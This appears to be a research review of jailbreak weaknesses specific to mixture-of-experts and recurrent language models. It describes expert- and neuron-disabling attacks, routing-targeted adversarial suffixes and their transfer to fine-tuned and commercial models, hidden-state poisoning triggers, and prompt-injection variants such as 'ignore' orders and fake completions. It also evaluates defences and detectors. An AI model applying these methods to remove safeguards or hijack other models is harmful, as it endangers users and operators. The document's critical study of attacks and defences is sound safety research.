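In models with sparse attention, each token can attend to only some of the earlier ones, so the prediction for many-shot jailbreaks depends on how the model selects those tokens. With a fixed pattern, such as a window of the last 128 tokens, the final request can't attend to distant examples directly. Information from those examples can still reach it through intermediate tokens, moving up to one window per layer, so twenty such layers could carry it about 2,500 tokens. In gpt-oss, the full-attention layers can also attend to distant examples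 directly.

Other designs select tokens by their content. Zhan and colleagues prove that one recurrent layer followed by one content-selecting layer can solve their table task with a state that grows only with the logarithm of n. With a fixed pattern that reads at most k tokens, the state must grow in proportion to n/k. This suggests that content-based selection preserves more of a many-shot jailbreak than a fixed window does. It could also help the attacker by picking out the examples closest to the request. But once the relevant examples contain more tokens than a layer can select, further examples may add little. These are inferences from a recall task, and a model's selection rule may behave differently on attack prompts.

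### A test that would settle the question

An evaluator could settle most of this by measuring how the number of examples affects the NLL of harmful answers and of correct answers on harmless tasks. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a suitable recurrent model because it refuses most plain harmful requests, and Mistral-7B could be the dense comparison. Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B are a matched pair, but they have no safety training, so they would suit only the harmless tasks.

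The harmless tasks should include one that requires only a general pattern, such as always answering in a certain style, and one that requires exact lookup. If the harmful curve resembles the style curve, the attack needs little memory. If it resembles the lookup curve, weak recall is protecting the model. Comparing the harmful curve with the style curve also helps to separate architecture from safety training:

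| Style task | Harmful answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps improving | NLL keeps falling | The attack carries over |
| Keeps improving | NLL levels off | Safety training limits the attack |
| Levels off | NLL levels off | The model learns little from further examples |
| Levels off | NLL keeps falling | The style task is a poor control |

All prompts need to fit within each model's usable context, which the evaluator should measure on the harmless tasks rather than take from the developer's stated limit. Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, so a second set of prompts should keep the length fixed and replace some of the harmful examples with ordinary conversation. Moving the harmful examples from the end of these prompts to the beginning would show how much information a recurrent model's state loses over ordinary text, as opposed to text an attacker writes to overwrite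 it.

Evaluators should sum the NLL over the whole answer, because per-token averages are hard to compare across tokenizers. They also need to sample replies and judge them, since a harmful answer can become much more likely while the model still refuses nearly every time.

The test has to cover a wide range of example counts. In the invented case above, with C = 6, α = 0.5 and no floor, the harmful answer has a probability of 35% at 32 examples and 69% at 256. A second curve with C = 5.5, α = 0.59 and a floor of 0.5 gives almost the same values at 1 and 8 examples. It reaches 30% at 32 examples, which would be hard to distinguish from 35% in a small test, but only 49% at 256. At 50 tokens per example, a context window of 2,048 tokens holds about 40 examples, too few to tell whether the gains are levelling off.

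If the curve levels off on a recurrent model, the evaluator could apply Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's additional training and repeat the test. If the plateau disappears, it came from the model's training rather than the size of its state. Extra training can also weaken refusals, so the evaluator would need to recheck how the model responds to plain harmful requests before comparing the two curves.

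## Testing for weaknesses in expert routing

Several papers claim that the router in an MoE model creates a weakness that dense transformers lack. They argue that refusal in some MoE models depends on a small set of experts, so the model will answer a harmful request if those experts are inactive or the router sends the request to other experts. If they are right, even thorough tests on a dense transformer would miss the weakness.

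### How researchers look for safety experts

Researchers run a model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, and record which experts process each token. For an expert e, the simplest score is

Δ_e = F_e(refused) − F_e(answered)

where F_e is the share of tokens that the router sends to that expert. In this invented example, a layer has four experts and uses two per token, so each column of shares adds up to 200%.

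| Expert | Refused requests | Answered requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | +2 points |
| B | 60% | 30% | +30 points |
| C | 30% | 42% | −12 points |
| D | 20% | 40% | −20 points |

Expert A processes the most tokens in refused requests, but it processes almost as many in other requests. Expert B is the better candidate for a safety expert, one that refusal depends on. To check, the researchers disable B and measure the refusal rate again. Suppose the refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 95% to 40% without B, but only to 90% without C or D. Disabling any expert does some damage, so only 50 points of the 55-point drop are evidence for B's role.

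The frequencies alone can mislead because refused and answered requests usually differ in topic. If most of the refused requests concern chemistry, and B also processes 55% of the tokens in harmless chemistry questions, only 5 of its 30 points relate to refusal. To test for this, *RASET* (2026) took harmless coding and translation tasks and added a prefix designed to make the model refuse them. Routing stayed stable when the reply changed to a refusal but shifted substantially when the task changed.

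Researchers control for topic to different degrees. *Large Language Lobotomy* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) pairs 390 harmful requests with harmless near-copies, which have similar wording but a different subject. *RouteHijack* (Xu and Belguith, 2026) keeps the request the same and compares the experts that process a refusal with those that process a harmful answer. *GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) chooses experts by how often they process harmful requests, which would favour expert A in the example. It then compares harmful and harmless requests to find the relevant neurons inside those experts.

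Counting only some of the selected experts can also exaggerate how concentrated refusal is. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found a few apparent safety experts in a gpt-oss model. Counting every expert the router selected for each token raised the entropy of the routing frequencies, a measure of their spread, by 38%, and most of the apparent concentration disappeared. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because no expert can receive more than a quarter of the selections when the router picks four per token. But the paper also found that, in models other than the gpt-oss model, safety experts did not reliably show where changing the model's activations would affect refusal.

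### Findings that require access to the weights

The largest effects come from changing a model's internals while it runs, which requires hosting the model or breaking into the system that hosts it.

SAFEx (Lai et al., 2025) disables whole experts. SteerMoE (Fayyaz et al., 2025) adjusts the router's scores to favour or avoid certain experts. GateBreaker disables individual neurons inside experts, and Large Language Lobotomy disables whole experts one after another until the model answers. The table shows average attack success rates.

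| Attack | Models | No attack | Attack | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFEx, rerun by Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues | 8 | 7.4% | 29.9% | Not reported in the rerun |
| SteerMoE, rerun by Xu and Belguith | 7 | 7.1% | 17.0% | Not reported in the rerun |
| GateBreaker | 8 | 7.4% | 64.9% | 11.8% |
| Large Language Lobotomy | 8 | 7.3% | 70.4% | 16.9% |

The SAFEx and SteerMoE figures come from researchers who were promoting a rival attack, so they may understate what the original methods can do. GateBreaker, Large Language Lobotomy and RouteHijack share an author, Lichao Wu, and test largely the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

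In *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) manipulated the routers themselves. Changing a small number of safety-critical routers was enough to turn refusals into harmful answers, according to the summary in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

In GateBreaker, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues disabled an average of 2.6% of the neurons in each targeted layer and tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of just over 300 harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 80.2% on gpt-oss-20b and from 1.3% to 69.0% on gpt-oss-120b. When they disabled the same number of neurons at random, the average success rate was 7.8% if the neurons came from all experts and 11.8% if they came only from the targeted experts. This suggests that the chosen neurons matter more to refusal than others in the same experts.

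The neurons also kept their role after fine-tuning. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues identified the neurons in one model and disabled the same neurons in eight differently trained versions of the models they had studied, which raised average attack success from about 18% to 68%. On a marketing version of gpt-oss-20b, success rose from zero to 84%. The intervention transferred between models with nearly the same weights, and it still requires control of the target model.

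Most of the Large Language Lobotomy attack's success depends on adapting to each request. The search disables experts and checks the reply many times for each request. When te Lintelo and colleagues instead disabled one fixed set of roughly a tenth of all experts for every request, average success never exceeded 27.5%. Disabling a random tenth gave 7.9%. This gap of about 20 points suggests that refusal is somewhat concentrated in particular experts, but much less than the 54-point gap between the adaptive attack and its random control would suggest.

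These experiments also cast doubt on the idea that the set of safety experts is small. At its most effective, the adaptive attack had disabled 19.5% of all experts on average, including 47.7% in Mixtral and 23.7% in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it had disabled 11.4%, or about 700 experts. GateBreaker disabled far fewer neurons, but it searched for them in six of Mixtral's eight experts per layer. Its success rate rose from 37.0% to 64.9% as it searched three times as many experts. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues themselves conclude that a dedicated safety expert may not exist and that refusal is distributed over a group of frequently used experts.

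The damage to the attacked model's general abilities varies. Large Language Lobotomy reduced scores on five general language benchmarks by 3.5 points on average and by 8.8 points on Mixtral. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, it reached a success rate of only 29.4% before the output became incoherent. GateBreaker reached 56.5% on the same model, probably because disabling single neurons preserves more of each expert's ordinary function.

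Te Lintelo and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with a model's weights can already remove its refusals by fine-tuning. These attacks therefore mainly make doing so easier. A model that users can reach only through an interface is at risk from these attacks only if text input alone can produce the same effect.

### Attacks that require only text input

RouteHijack and Misrouter both optimize text against an open MoE model using a search that targets its routing. The attacker needs that model's weights to build the text but can then send it to any other model as an ordinary prompt.

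Xu and Belguith used RouteHijack to build one suffix for each of seven MoE models and tested it on 313 harmful requests. On the models they were built for, the suffixes had an average success rate of 69.3%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary GCG. Xu and Belguith argue that GCG works poorly on MoE models because the router's all-or-nothing choice of experts disrupts the gradients. But a router doesn't necessarily stop GCG, which succeeded on 78.6% of requests to DeepSeek-MoE-16B, close to RouteHijack's 89.1%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, GCG failed on every request, while RouteHijack succeeded on 70.6%.

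They then sent the suffixes unchanged to five related models. Each target shares its architecture with the source model but had different later training.

| Target | No attack | Transferred suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original release | 6.4% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning version | 0.6% | 27.8% |
| Mixtral variant trained on human preferences | 23.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen1.5 variant for general knowledge | 18.5% | 83.3% |
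| Qwen1.5 variant for code | 88.9% | 95.9% |

The gains of 18 to 65 points on the first four targets are unlikely to be due to chance. The coding model already complied with most plain requests, so its result adds little evidence. If a company fine-tunes an open MoE model and deploys it, keeping the new weights private may not protect it from a suffix built on the public ones.

The table can't show whether targeting the routing made the suffixes transfer, because Xu and Belguith did not send ordinary GCG suffixes to the same targets. Fei, He and colleagues (2026), in *MISROUTER*, did make this comparison, on fine-tuned versions of six open MoE models:

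| Family of the fine-tuned target | No attack | GCG | Misrouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0% | 32% | 48% |
| Mixtral | 6% | 18% | 22% |
| Qwen1.5 | 32% | 74% | 88% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 46% | 58% |
| Average | 8% | 29% | 38% |

Ordinary suffixes gained 21 points over plain requests, and targeting the routing added 9 more. Most of the transfer between closely related MoE models therefore doesn't require an attack on routing. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so a difference such as 4% versus 10% is about three replies, although Misrouter did better in all six families.

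Transfer to commercial services was much weaker. Fei and colleagues sent text built on open MoE models to six services, using two sets of requests. Plain requests succeeded 0 to 6.7% of the time, GCG 0 to 1.7%, and Misrouter alone 0 to 10%. Fei and colleagues call GCG's transfer near zero, which matches what Hofer and colleagues found for text optimized on a dense Qwen model. But Misrouter averaged only about 4%, compared with 1.5% for plain requests.

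The paper's headline figure for these services is higher because it is for Misrouter combined with FFA, an existing written jailbreak. The combination had an average success rate of 39.7%, compared with 20.8% for a group of four earlier attacks that includes GCG. FFA alone averaged about 35%, so adding Misrouter gained roughly 5 points. On Mistral's service, FFA alone succeeded on more than 90% of requests.

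It is also unclear how many of the services use experts. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4o mini, and Phi-4, which Fei and colleagues count as an MoE service, appears to be dense. If it is, Misrouter's rise from 0% to 6% on Phi-4 for one set of requests can't have come from redirecting experts.

Measurements of routing inside the open models also leave some doubt about whether the attacks work by changing routing. On Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, the RouteHijack suffix succeeded 72.2% of the time even though the share of routing weight on safety experts at the end of the prompt rose slightly. The model did use fewer safety experts while writing its harmful answers, but Xu and Belguith had defined safety experts as those that are less active in harmful text, so any successful jailbreak might produce the same change. Across all seven models, the parts of the search that target routing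 succeeded only 29.1% of the time when used alone. Fei and colleagues found that some written jailbreaks shifted routing further in the intended direction than Misrouter did, without succeeding more often.

Xu and Belguith also tested RouteHijack on the hybrid Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They built the suffix on text, then presented the request and suffix together as an image, which raised success from 0% to 35.3%. This suggests that a suffix can work in a hybrid MoE model. But the role of routing remains unclear, because the image reaches the router as different tokens from those used in the search and there was no GCG control.

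### Testing whether the weakness is specific to sparse models

Random controls show only that the chosen experts or neurons matter more than others in the same model. To show that MoE models are more fragile than dense ones, an experiment would also have to run the same test on a dense model of equal size. None of the experiments in GateBreaker, Large Language Lobotomy, RouteHijack or Routing-Aware Safety Alignment does this.

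| Paper | Random comparison | Dense control of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| *GateBreaker* | Random neurons, across all experts and within the targeted ones | No |
| *Large Language Lobotomy* | Random experts, matched in number | No |
| *RouteHijack* | None, but compares two ways of choosing experts | No |
| *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment* | Random experts, matched in number | No |

The missing control matters because refusal in dense models also depends on particular neurons. Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing such neurons sharply increased attack success, including *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Refusal may also depend on particular attention heads in both dense and MoE transformers, but none of these expert or neuron tests disabled attention heads.

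GateBreaker provides indirect evidence that sparse routing doesn't fully explain the weakness. Four of its eight models have shared experts, which process every token and so work like a dense feed-forward layer. Disabling the chosen neurons only in the shared experts gave an average attack success rate of 36.6%, compared with 38.8% for only the routed experts and 65.3% for both. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared experts had a much larger effect than the routed experts, with success rates of 42.2% and 13.1%. A large part of the weakness in these models is therefore in components that the router can't bypass.

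Researchers have compared MoE and dense models on other kinds of robustness. *MoE-RBench* (2024) found that MoE models did better than dense ones on classification tasks with unfamiliar data, but this has little bearing on whether refusal is easier to remove in MoE models.

A direct test would be fairly simple for GateBreaker, since dense models also have neurons. Researchers could apply the same method to Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-32B, disable the same share of feed-forward neurons in each, and repeat the test with random neurons. If A is the success rate with chosen neurons and R the rate with random ones, the effect of the sparse design is

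(A_MoE − R_MoE) − (A_dense − R_dense)

With GateBreaker's averages, the first bracket is 64.9 − 11.8, or 53.1 points. If the dense model's figures were 55% and 8%, the second bracket would be 47 points, leaving only about 6 points attributable to the sparse design. If they were 15% and 8%, about 46 points would be left. Researchers should use the original release of Qwen3-30B-A3B for this test, because the version that Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues attacked came out later and had different safety training.

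Disabling whole experts is harder to match in a dense model, which has no ready-made units to remove. Researchers could divide its feed-forward neurons into blocks the size of one expert and search those blocks in the same way. Grouping neurons that tend to be active together would make a fairer comparison than grouping them at random, because an MoE model's experts specialize during training.

### Training with routing in view

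The strongest evidence that routing itself affects safety comes from work on a defence. Liang and colleagues suspected that ordinary safety fine-tuning may train an MoE model's router to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse, without correcting the experts that answer them.

To test this, they fine-tuned all the parameters of OLMoE, a small open MoE model, until it gave harmless replies to 99 to 100% of prompts from three existing jailbreaks. They then forced the fine-tuned model to process each prompt with the original model's choice of experts. The share of harmless replies fell to between 54% and 61%, so part of the safety gain must have depended on the new routing. The original model's share was only 10 to 47%, so the training had changed something besides the routing.

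Liang and colleagues' defence, RASA, alternates between two steps. It first holds the routing fixed and retrains only the experts that are more active when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses. It then trains the router to treat a jailbreak more like the plain harmful request behind it. Liang and colleagues call the retrained experts "safety-critical", although other papers use that term for experts that support refusal. When they forced the original routing on a model trained with RASA, 94 to 96% of replies remained harmless. This test somewhat favours RASA because RASA trains its experts under fixed routing.

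These are the results after training on all three jailbreaks:

| Measure | OLMoE, original | OLMoE, RASA | Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | Qwen3-30B-A3B, RASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies, FlipAttack | 47% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Harmless replies, DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Harmless replies, Persuasion | 24% | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17% | 24% | 5% | 24% |
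| GSM8K mathematics score | 62% | 71% | 94% | 92% |

RASA's main drawback is over-refusal. It raised the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that Qwen3-30B-A3B refused from one in twenty to almost one in four. Fine-tuning all the parameters caused much more over-refusal, with rates of 50 to 97%. RASA also requires successful jailbreaks to train on and a model that already refuses the plain versions of the same requests.

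A comparison with random experts supports RASA's selection. In the OLMoE model trained with RASA, Liang and colleagues restored the original weights of the 10 to 15% of experts per layer that RASA had selected. The rate of harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%, compared with 92% when they restored the same number of random experts. Copying only the retrained experts into the original model raised the rate from 10% to 74%.

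RASA's protection against unfamiliar attacks is less certain. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B only on Persuasion, all of its replies to that jailbreak became harmless, but none of its replies to FlipAttack and only 6% of its replies to DeepInception were harmless. Training on several jailbreaks helped with new harmful requests, but that test used the same three jailbreaks. In a test where the attacker adapted over several turns, a version of RASA designed for conversations raised the rate of harmless replies from 20% to between 45% and 55%.

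Liang and colleagues also built a suffix attack designed to bypass the retrained experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE model, 60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one attack on one small model.

Other defences that act on routing have done less well. SafeMoE fine-tuning keeps a model's routing close to that of a safe reference model. In Liang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B fine-tuned this way gave harmless replies only 8 to 13% of the time under the same three jailbreaks, and over-refusal rose to 23%. Fei and colleagues tried strengthening weakly protected experts and sending more tokens to the safest ones. They report that neither stopped Misrouter effectively, and they expect both to make the model less efficient or less useful.

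## Testing for weaknesses in recurrent memory

Recurrent models carry earlier text in a fixed-size state, which may give them a weakness of their own. If a few well-chosen tokens can overwrite that state, the model may lose the earlier text.

### How a few tokens can displace earlier text

Suppose a recurrent model has stored some of a document's content in its state, and each of the next six tokens halves whatever the state already held. Only 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, of the document's contribution then remains. The newest tokens' contributions are still close to full strength, so they dominate what the model reads from the state next. A transformer could still attend to the document in its cache when answering a later question.

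In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, a team at Ghent University derived a general condition for this. Let ‖h‖ be the size of the state before the attack, m the size of the largest contribution that one attack token can make, and ρ an upper limit on the fraction of the state that survives each attack token. After L tokens, at most ρ^L ‖h‖ of the old state remains, so the last token can outweigh it once

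L > log(‖h‖ / m) / log(1/ρ)

If the state is 20 times as large as m, the attack needs five tokens when ρ is 0.5 and 299 when ρ is 0.99. Every decay factor in Mamba-2 is below 1, so any long enough text satisfies the condition. The formula therefore describes ordinary forgetting as well as an attack, and an attacker has to find a short string that causes unusually strong decay. Mamba-2 makes this harder in one way, because it divides the state into parts with separate decay factors and the string has to lower many of them at once.

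Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, used gradients to find inputs that cause such decay in Mamba. These inputs lowered the largest decay factor from 0.98 to 0.32 and cut accuracy by 42 to 53 percentage points on tests of recall, long-text questions, mathematics and code. According to the abstract, memory collapses from millions of tokens to dozens, but by the paper's formula, that change in the decay factor reduces the limit on memory only about 56-fold if the other terms stay the same.

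A hybrid has some protection against a trigger placed after a document, because it computes the document's keys and values before it reads the trigger. The trigger can't alter them and can only affect how later tokens look them up. Zeng, Feng and Chen showed that recurrent layers help build the query for that lookup, but these layers can build it from a question that comes after the trigger.

Later attention layers can also compensate for a failed lookup. Zeng and colleagues removed the recurrent block that builds the query in Qwen3.5-9B. The attention layer that normally performs the lookup then put only 6% of its attention on the right entry, down from 83%, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers found the entry. The 0.8-billion-parameter version recovered much less, and its accuracy fell to 13%.

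Attention can't fully replace the recurrent layers. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó removed all the recurrent layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 48.9% to 25.0%, the level of guessing. Removing the attention layers instead lowered the score to 21.4%. But removing equal numbers of randomly chosen layers lowered average accuracy over five tests by about as much, so the damage may have little to do with memory. A trigger leaves every layer working, so its effect should be milder.

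### Measuring forgetting

The Ghent team built a benchmark from 120 abstracts of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, with two true-or-false questions about each. In the main test, the model reads one target abstract, a short trigger and six unrelated abstracts, then answers the questions about the target. The score is

max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

so 0 means guessing and 1 means that every answer is right.

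The seven triggers are short handwritten lines that either tell the model to ignore earlier text or imitate a reply or system message. Writing them requires no access to the model. The team also varied the prompt by adding a warning at the start, a reminder of the target paper's title before the questions, or both.

| Model | Architecture | Prompt | No trigger | Range over seven triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
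| Mamba-2.8B | SSM | Plain | 0.242 | 0.017–0.200 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Dense | Plain | 0.033 | 0.004–0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Dense | Plain | 1.000 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid and MoE | Plain | 1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | SSM | With reminder | 0.117 | 0.058–0.267 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid and MoE | With reminder | 0.892 | 0.683–1.000 |

The triggers had a modest effect on Mamba. Its score fell by 62% on average, but the score started low, so accuracy fell only from about 62% to 55%. Over all four versions of the prompt, five of the triggers lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 points, and the other two lowered it by less than 2 points.

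Pythia, which was trained on the same data as Mamba, did not get worse on average. The Ghent team reports an average rise of 41%, though the scores in its results table imply about 59%. Either rise is at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Pythia's initial scores were too close to chance for this to show much. SmolLM3 stayed near a perfect score, but it has had instruction training and Mamba has not. Neither comparison isolates the effect of architecture, because neither controls for both ability and training.

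Nemotron's one clear drop, from 0.892 to 0.683, corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 95% to 84%. If the 240 answers per condition are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy is about 5 to 16 percentage points. Nemotron did slightly better with the other six triggers than with none. It has 6 attention layers and 23 Mamba-2 layers, almost twice Jamba's ratio of attention to Mamba layers. Yet Jamba resisted all seven triggers, so a larger share of attention layers evidently doesn't guarantee more protection.

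The seven triggers had mixed effects on Mamba-2. The Ghent team then had another language model propose new triggers and revise them according to the scores. Of 95 triggers, 37 reduced Mamba-2's accuracy to 0. But without a trigger, its accuracy over 240 answers was only about 56%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The team also selected triggers by their scores on the same benchmark, so the lowest scores partly reflect chance.

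### Whether the triggers erase the state

The Ghent team's explanation is that the triggers irreversibly overwrite information in the state. Several of its own results complicate this.

An automated search found strings that brought the first layer's state to nearly the same value whatever text came before them. Most of these strings damaged Mamba's answers less than the handwritten triggers did, so overwriting the first layer's state is not enough to make the model fail.

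A trigger's wording also mattered less than its form. A false reply claiming that the earlier content had been deleted lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points, and a matching reply claiming that the content had been kept still lowered it by 5.4 points. The Ghent team takes this as evidence that the model isn't simply obeying an instruction to forget. But if a model has no instruction training, a false reply could also confuse it about the format of the questions and answers, which would lower its score even if the abstract were still in its state.

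Reminding Mamba of the target paper's title reduced the average loss from 62% to about 40% and raised the lowest score from 0.017 to 0.150 under the same trigger. A title can't restore facts that the state has lost completely, so some of the abstract had probably survived. Each of these scores has a margin of error of roughly 0.12, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The team then looked for the damage in Mamba's middle layers. It reports a correlation of −0.97 between benchmark scores and the size of one layer's output just after the trigger, but that figure appears to include a scoring error. Under one trigger, a faulty extraction method cut off the first letter of every answer, so correct answers counted as wrong. The team corrected that trigger's score in the main results. With the corrected scores, the correlation is only −0.1 to −0.2, and setting the trigger's score back to 0 reproduces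 the −0.97.

Researchers could test the explanation more directly by training a simple classifier to recover facts about the abstract from Mamba's state before and after a trigger. If the classifier still succeeds after the trigger, the information is still in the state and the model is failing to use it.

These experiments all use harmless questions, so none of them measures jailbreaking. Bonetto calls the result "capability denial" and compares it to a denial-of-service attack, which stops a system from working. A trigger can't erase refusal training, because the effects of that training are stored in the model's weights.

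When a developer writes rules at the start of a prompt, such as a ban on sharing certain data, a recurrent model has to carry them in its state. The Ghent team warns that a model could forget these rules but did not test this.

### A trigger that broke Jamba and Pythia

Jamba's score fell to 0 under one string found by an automated search. The string includes a special token that marks the end of a text. Pythia's score also fell to 0 under this string, although Pythia has no recurrent state. SmolLM3 and two Llama models resisted it. The Ghent team accepts that the failure is probably not specific to recurrent memory. Nemotron scored 0.958 under the special token alone.

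Even the collapse may be partly a scoring error. In an appendix, the team attributes Mamba's score of 0 under the special token alone to the same fault in extracting replies. The faulty method removes special tokens from the decoded text but still cuts it at the original prompt's length, which can delete a one-word answer. If the team scored Jamba and Pythia this way, whether a model appeared to collapse would depend on how its tokenizer treats that string, regardless of architecture. Raw accuracy would distinguish guessing from deleted answers, because guessing gives about 50% and deleted answers give 0%. The benchmark score is 0 in both cases.

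### Prompt injection against a hybrid

The main evidence that the weakness extends to hybrids comes from prompt injection tests. The Ghent team inserted instructions for one task into the input for another, using three tasks (judging sentiment, detecting spam and spotting duplicate sentences). It compared the plain injected instruction with versions preceded by line breaks or similar characters ("escape"), an order to disregard earlier instructions ("ignore"), a false reply ("fake completion"), or all three. The table gives each version's average attack success value, where 1 is the highest, and the ratio of that value to the plain version's.

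| Attack | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape | 0.565 (1.15) | 0.467 (1.16) | 0.388 (1.43) |
| Ignore | 0.612 (1.25) | 0.498 (1.24) | 0.142 (0.52) |
| Fake completion | 0.713 (1.46) | 0.380 (0.94) | 0.398 (1.46) |
| Combined | 0.743 (1.52) | 0.510 (1.27) | 0.165 (0.61) |

The combined attack raised Jamba's rate the most and lowered that of the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama. The Ghent team treats this as evidence of a weakness specific to SSM layers. The team attributes Llama's lower rate to the attack's order to disregard earlier instructions, which also made that strongly safety-trained model more resistant when used alone.

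That explanation fits the figures, but it weakens the case that architecture has an effect. If safety training caused the larger Llama's rate to fall, its result under the combined attack isn't evidence of what attention does. That leaves the comparison between Jamba, at 1.52, and the smaller Llama, at 1.27, which differ in developer, size and training as well as architecture.

The fake completion is a better test, because false replies accounted for most of the forgetting in Mamba. Used alone, it raised the success rate by the same factor, 1.46, on Jamba and the larger Llama, so an increase of that proportion doesn't require a recurrent state. In absolute terms, Jamba's rate rose by 22 points and the larger Llama's by 13, but the smaller Llama's fell by 2. The two Llama models moved in opposite directions under three of the four modified attacks, so a difference between Jamba and either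 one could easily come from something other than recurrence.

Jamba was the most vulnerable of the three models under every version, including the plain one. This result can help a team choose among the three, but it doesn't establish that hybrids in general are more vulnerable. The Alan Turing Institute's comparison also found high vulnerability to injection in some models with Mamba-2 layers, but it did not test triggers that target the state.

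An intervention inside Jamba could test whether the trigger works through the recurrent states or through attention. Researchers would save the recurrent states just before the trigger and restore them just after it, leaving the trigger in the attention cache. If the injection's success rate then fell back to the plain rate, the recurrent states would be responsible for the increase, and if it stayed high, attention would be.

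### A missing instruction-tuned Mamba model

The Ghent team acknowledges that its comparison lacks a Mamba model as capable as SmolLM3 and writes that, to its knowledge, no open instruction-tuned Mamba of comparable size exists. This may be true of models with about 3 billion parameters and the original Mamba layers, but other models could fill much of the gap.

Falcon-Mamba-7B, the safety-trained SSM that Bosco and Srinivasan attacked, is about two and a half times the size of Mamba-2.8B. It is much closer in size to Mamba-2.8B than the 52-billion-parameter Jamba is, and the team did test Jamba. If Falcon-Mamba scored well without a trigger, the benchmark could show how much a trigger lowers a capable SSM's score. Mistral-7B could again be the dense comparison, though its training differs. The experiment could also measure whether triggers affect refusal.

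Llamba-3B, the converted Llama model, is almost exactly the right size and could also be compared with its transformer counterpart, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that the weakness is architectural is supported only by the theory and by a modest effect in one SSM that had no instruction training.

### Other proposed attacks on the state

*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models* (Parmar, 2026) proposes several more attacks on recurrent memory but tests only some of them, on models with at most 6 million parameters. In one experiment, a small SSM read artificial DNA sequences 200 letters long. Changing 50 letters chosen to disturb the state moved the state beyond a set threshold at 51.9% of time steps, compared with 8.6% for random changes. In another experiment, optimized changes to the input altered the output 11 to 156 times as much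 as random changes of the same size.

These results show that an attacker who can optimize the input can disturb a recurrent state far more than noise does. They don't show that this weakness is specific to SSMs, because Parmar did not run the same tests on a transformer, where optimized changes would probably also have a larger effect than random ones.

Two tests closer to language-model memory found no weakness. Filling the context with varied text to crowd out an earlier fact caused no forgetting, and inputs designed to freeze or erase the state had no more effect than random ones. The small model lacks the input-dependent decay that Mamba uses, so Parmar treats both results as inconclusive about Mamba's safety.

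### Detecting poisoned text

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), by the same researchers as the poisoning study, describes a detector that screens documents before another model reads them. The detector runs each document through a separate Mamba model, summarizes the model's layer outputs at each token, and uses a conventional classifier to decide whether the token belongs to a trigger. It counts a document as poisoned if at least one token scores above a threshold.

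The test used 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: one clean, one with triggers, and one with harmless lines of similar form in the same places as the triggers. The measure is F1, which combines the share of poisoned documents caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Triggers in the test | F1 for documents |
|---|---|
| All used in training | 99.3% |
| One held out at a time | 96.9% on average |
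| A group of similar triggers held out | 91.6% on average, 82.2% for the hardest group |

The 99.3% figure therefore applies to familiar triggers. The classifier can learn to recognize these phrases, although Le Mercier and colleagues argue that it can't simply memorize them because it examines one token at a time. Mamba's output at each token already depends on the tokens before it. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 in each setting, which an operator couldn't do for attacks not yet seen.

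False alarms would be a greater problem in practice than these figures suggest, because poisoned documents would be rarer than in the test set, where they make up a third of the total. With familiar triggers, the detector catches 99.4% of poisoned résumés and wrongly flags about 0.4% of clean ones. If 1 résumé in 100 were poisoned, about 71% of its alarms would be correct. For the hardest group of unfamiliar triggers, it catches 82.6% of poisoned résumés and wrongly flags about 9% of clean ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct at the same poisoning rate. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend human review of flagged résumés, partly because common features such as semicolons and the word "I" can cause false alarms.

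CLASP has not been tested on other kinds of document or against an attacker who knows how it works. All 15 triggers in its evaluation were handwritten. An adaptive attacker lowered the F1 of Bonetto's SpectralGuard, which instead monitors decay inside the model, from 0.961 to 0.842. Such an attacker may lower CLASP's score by at least as much, since it already falls that far on unfamiliar triggers that weren't written to evade it.

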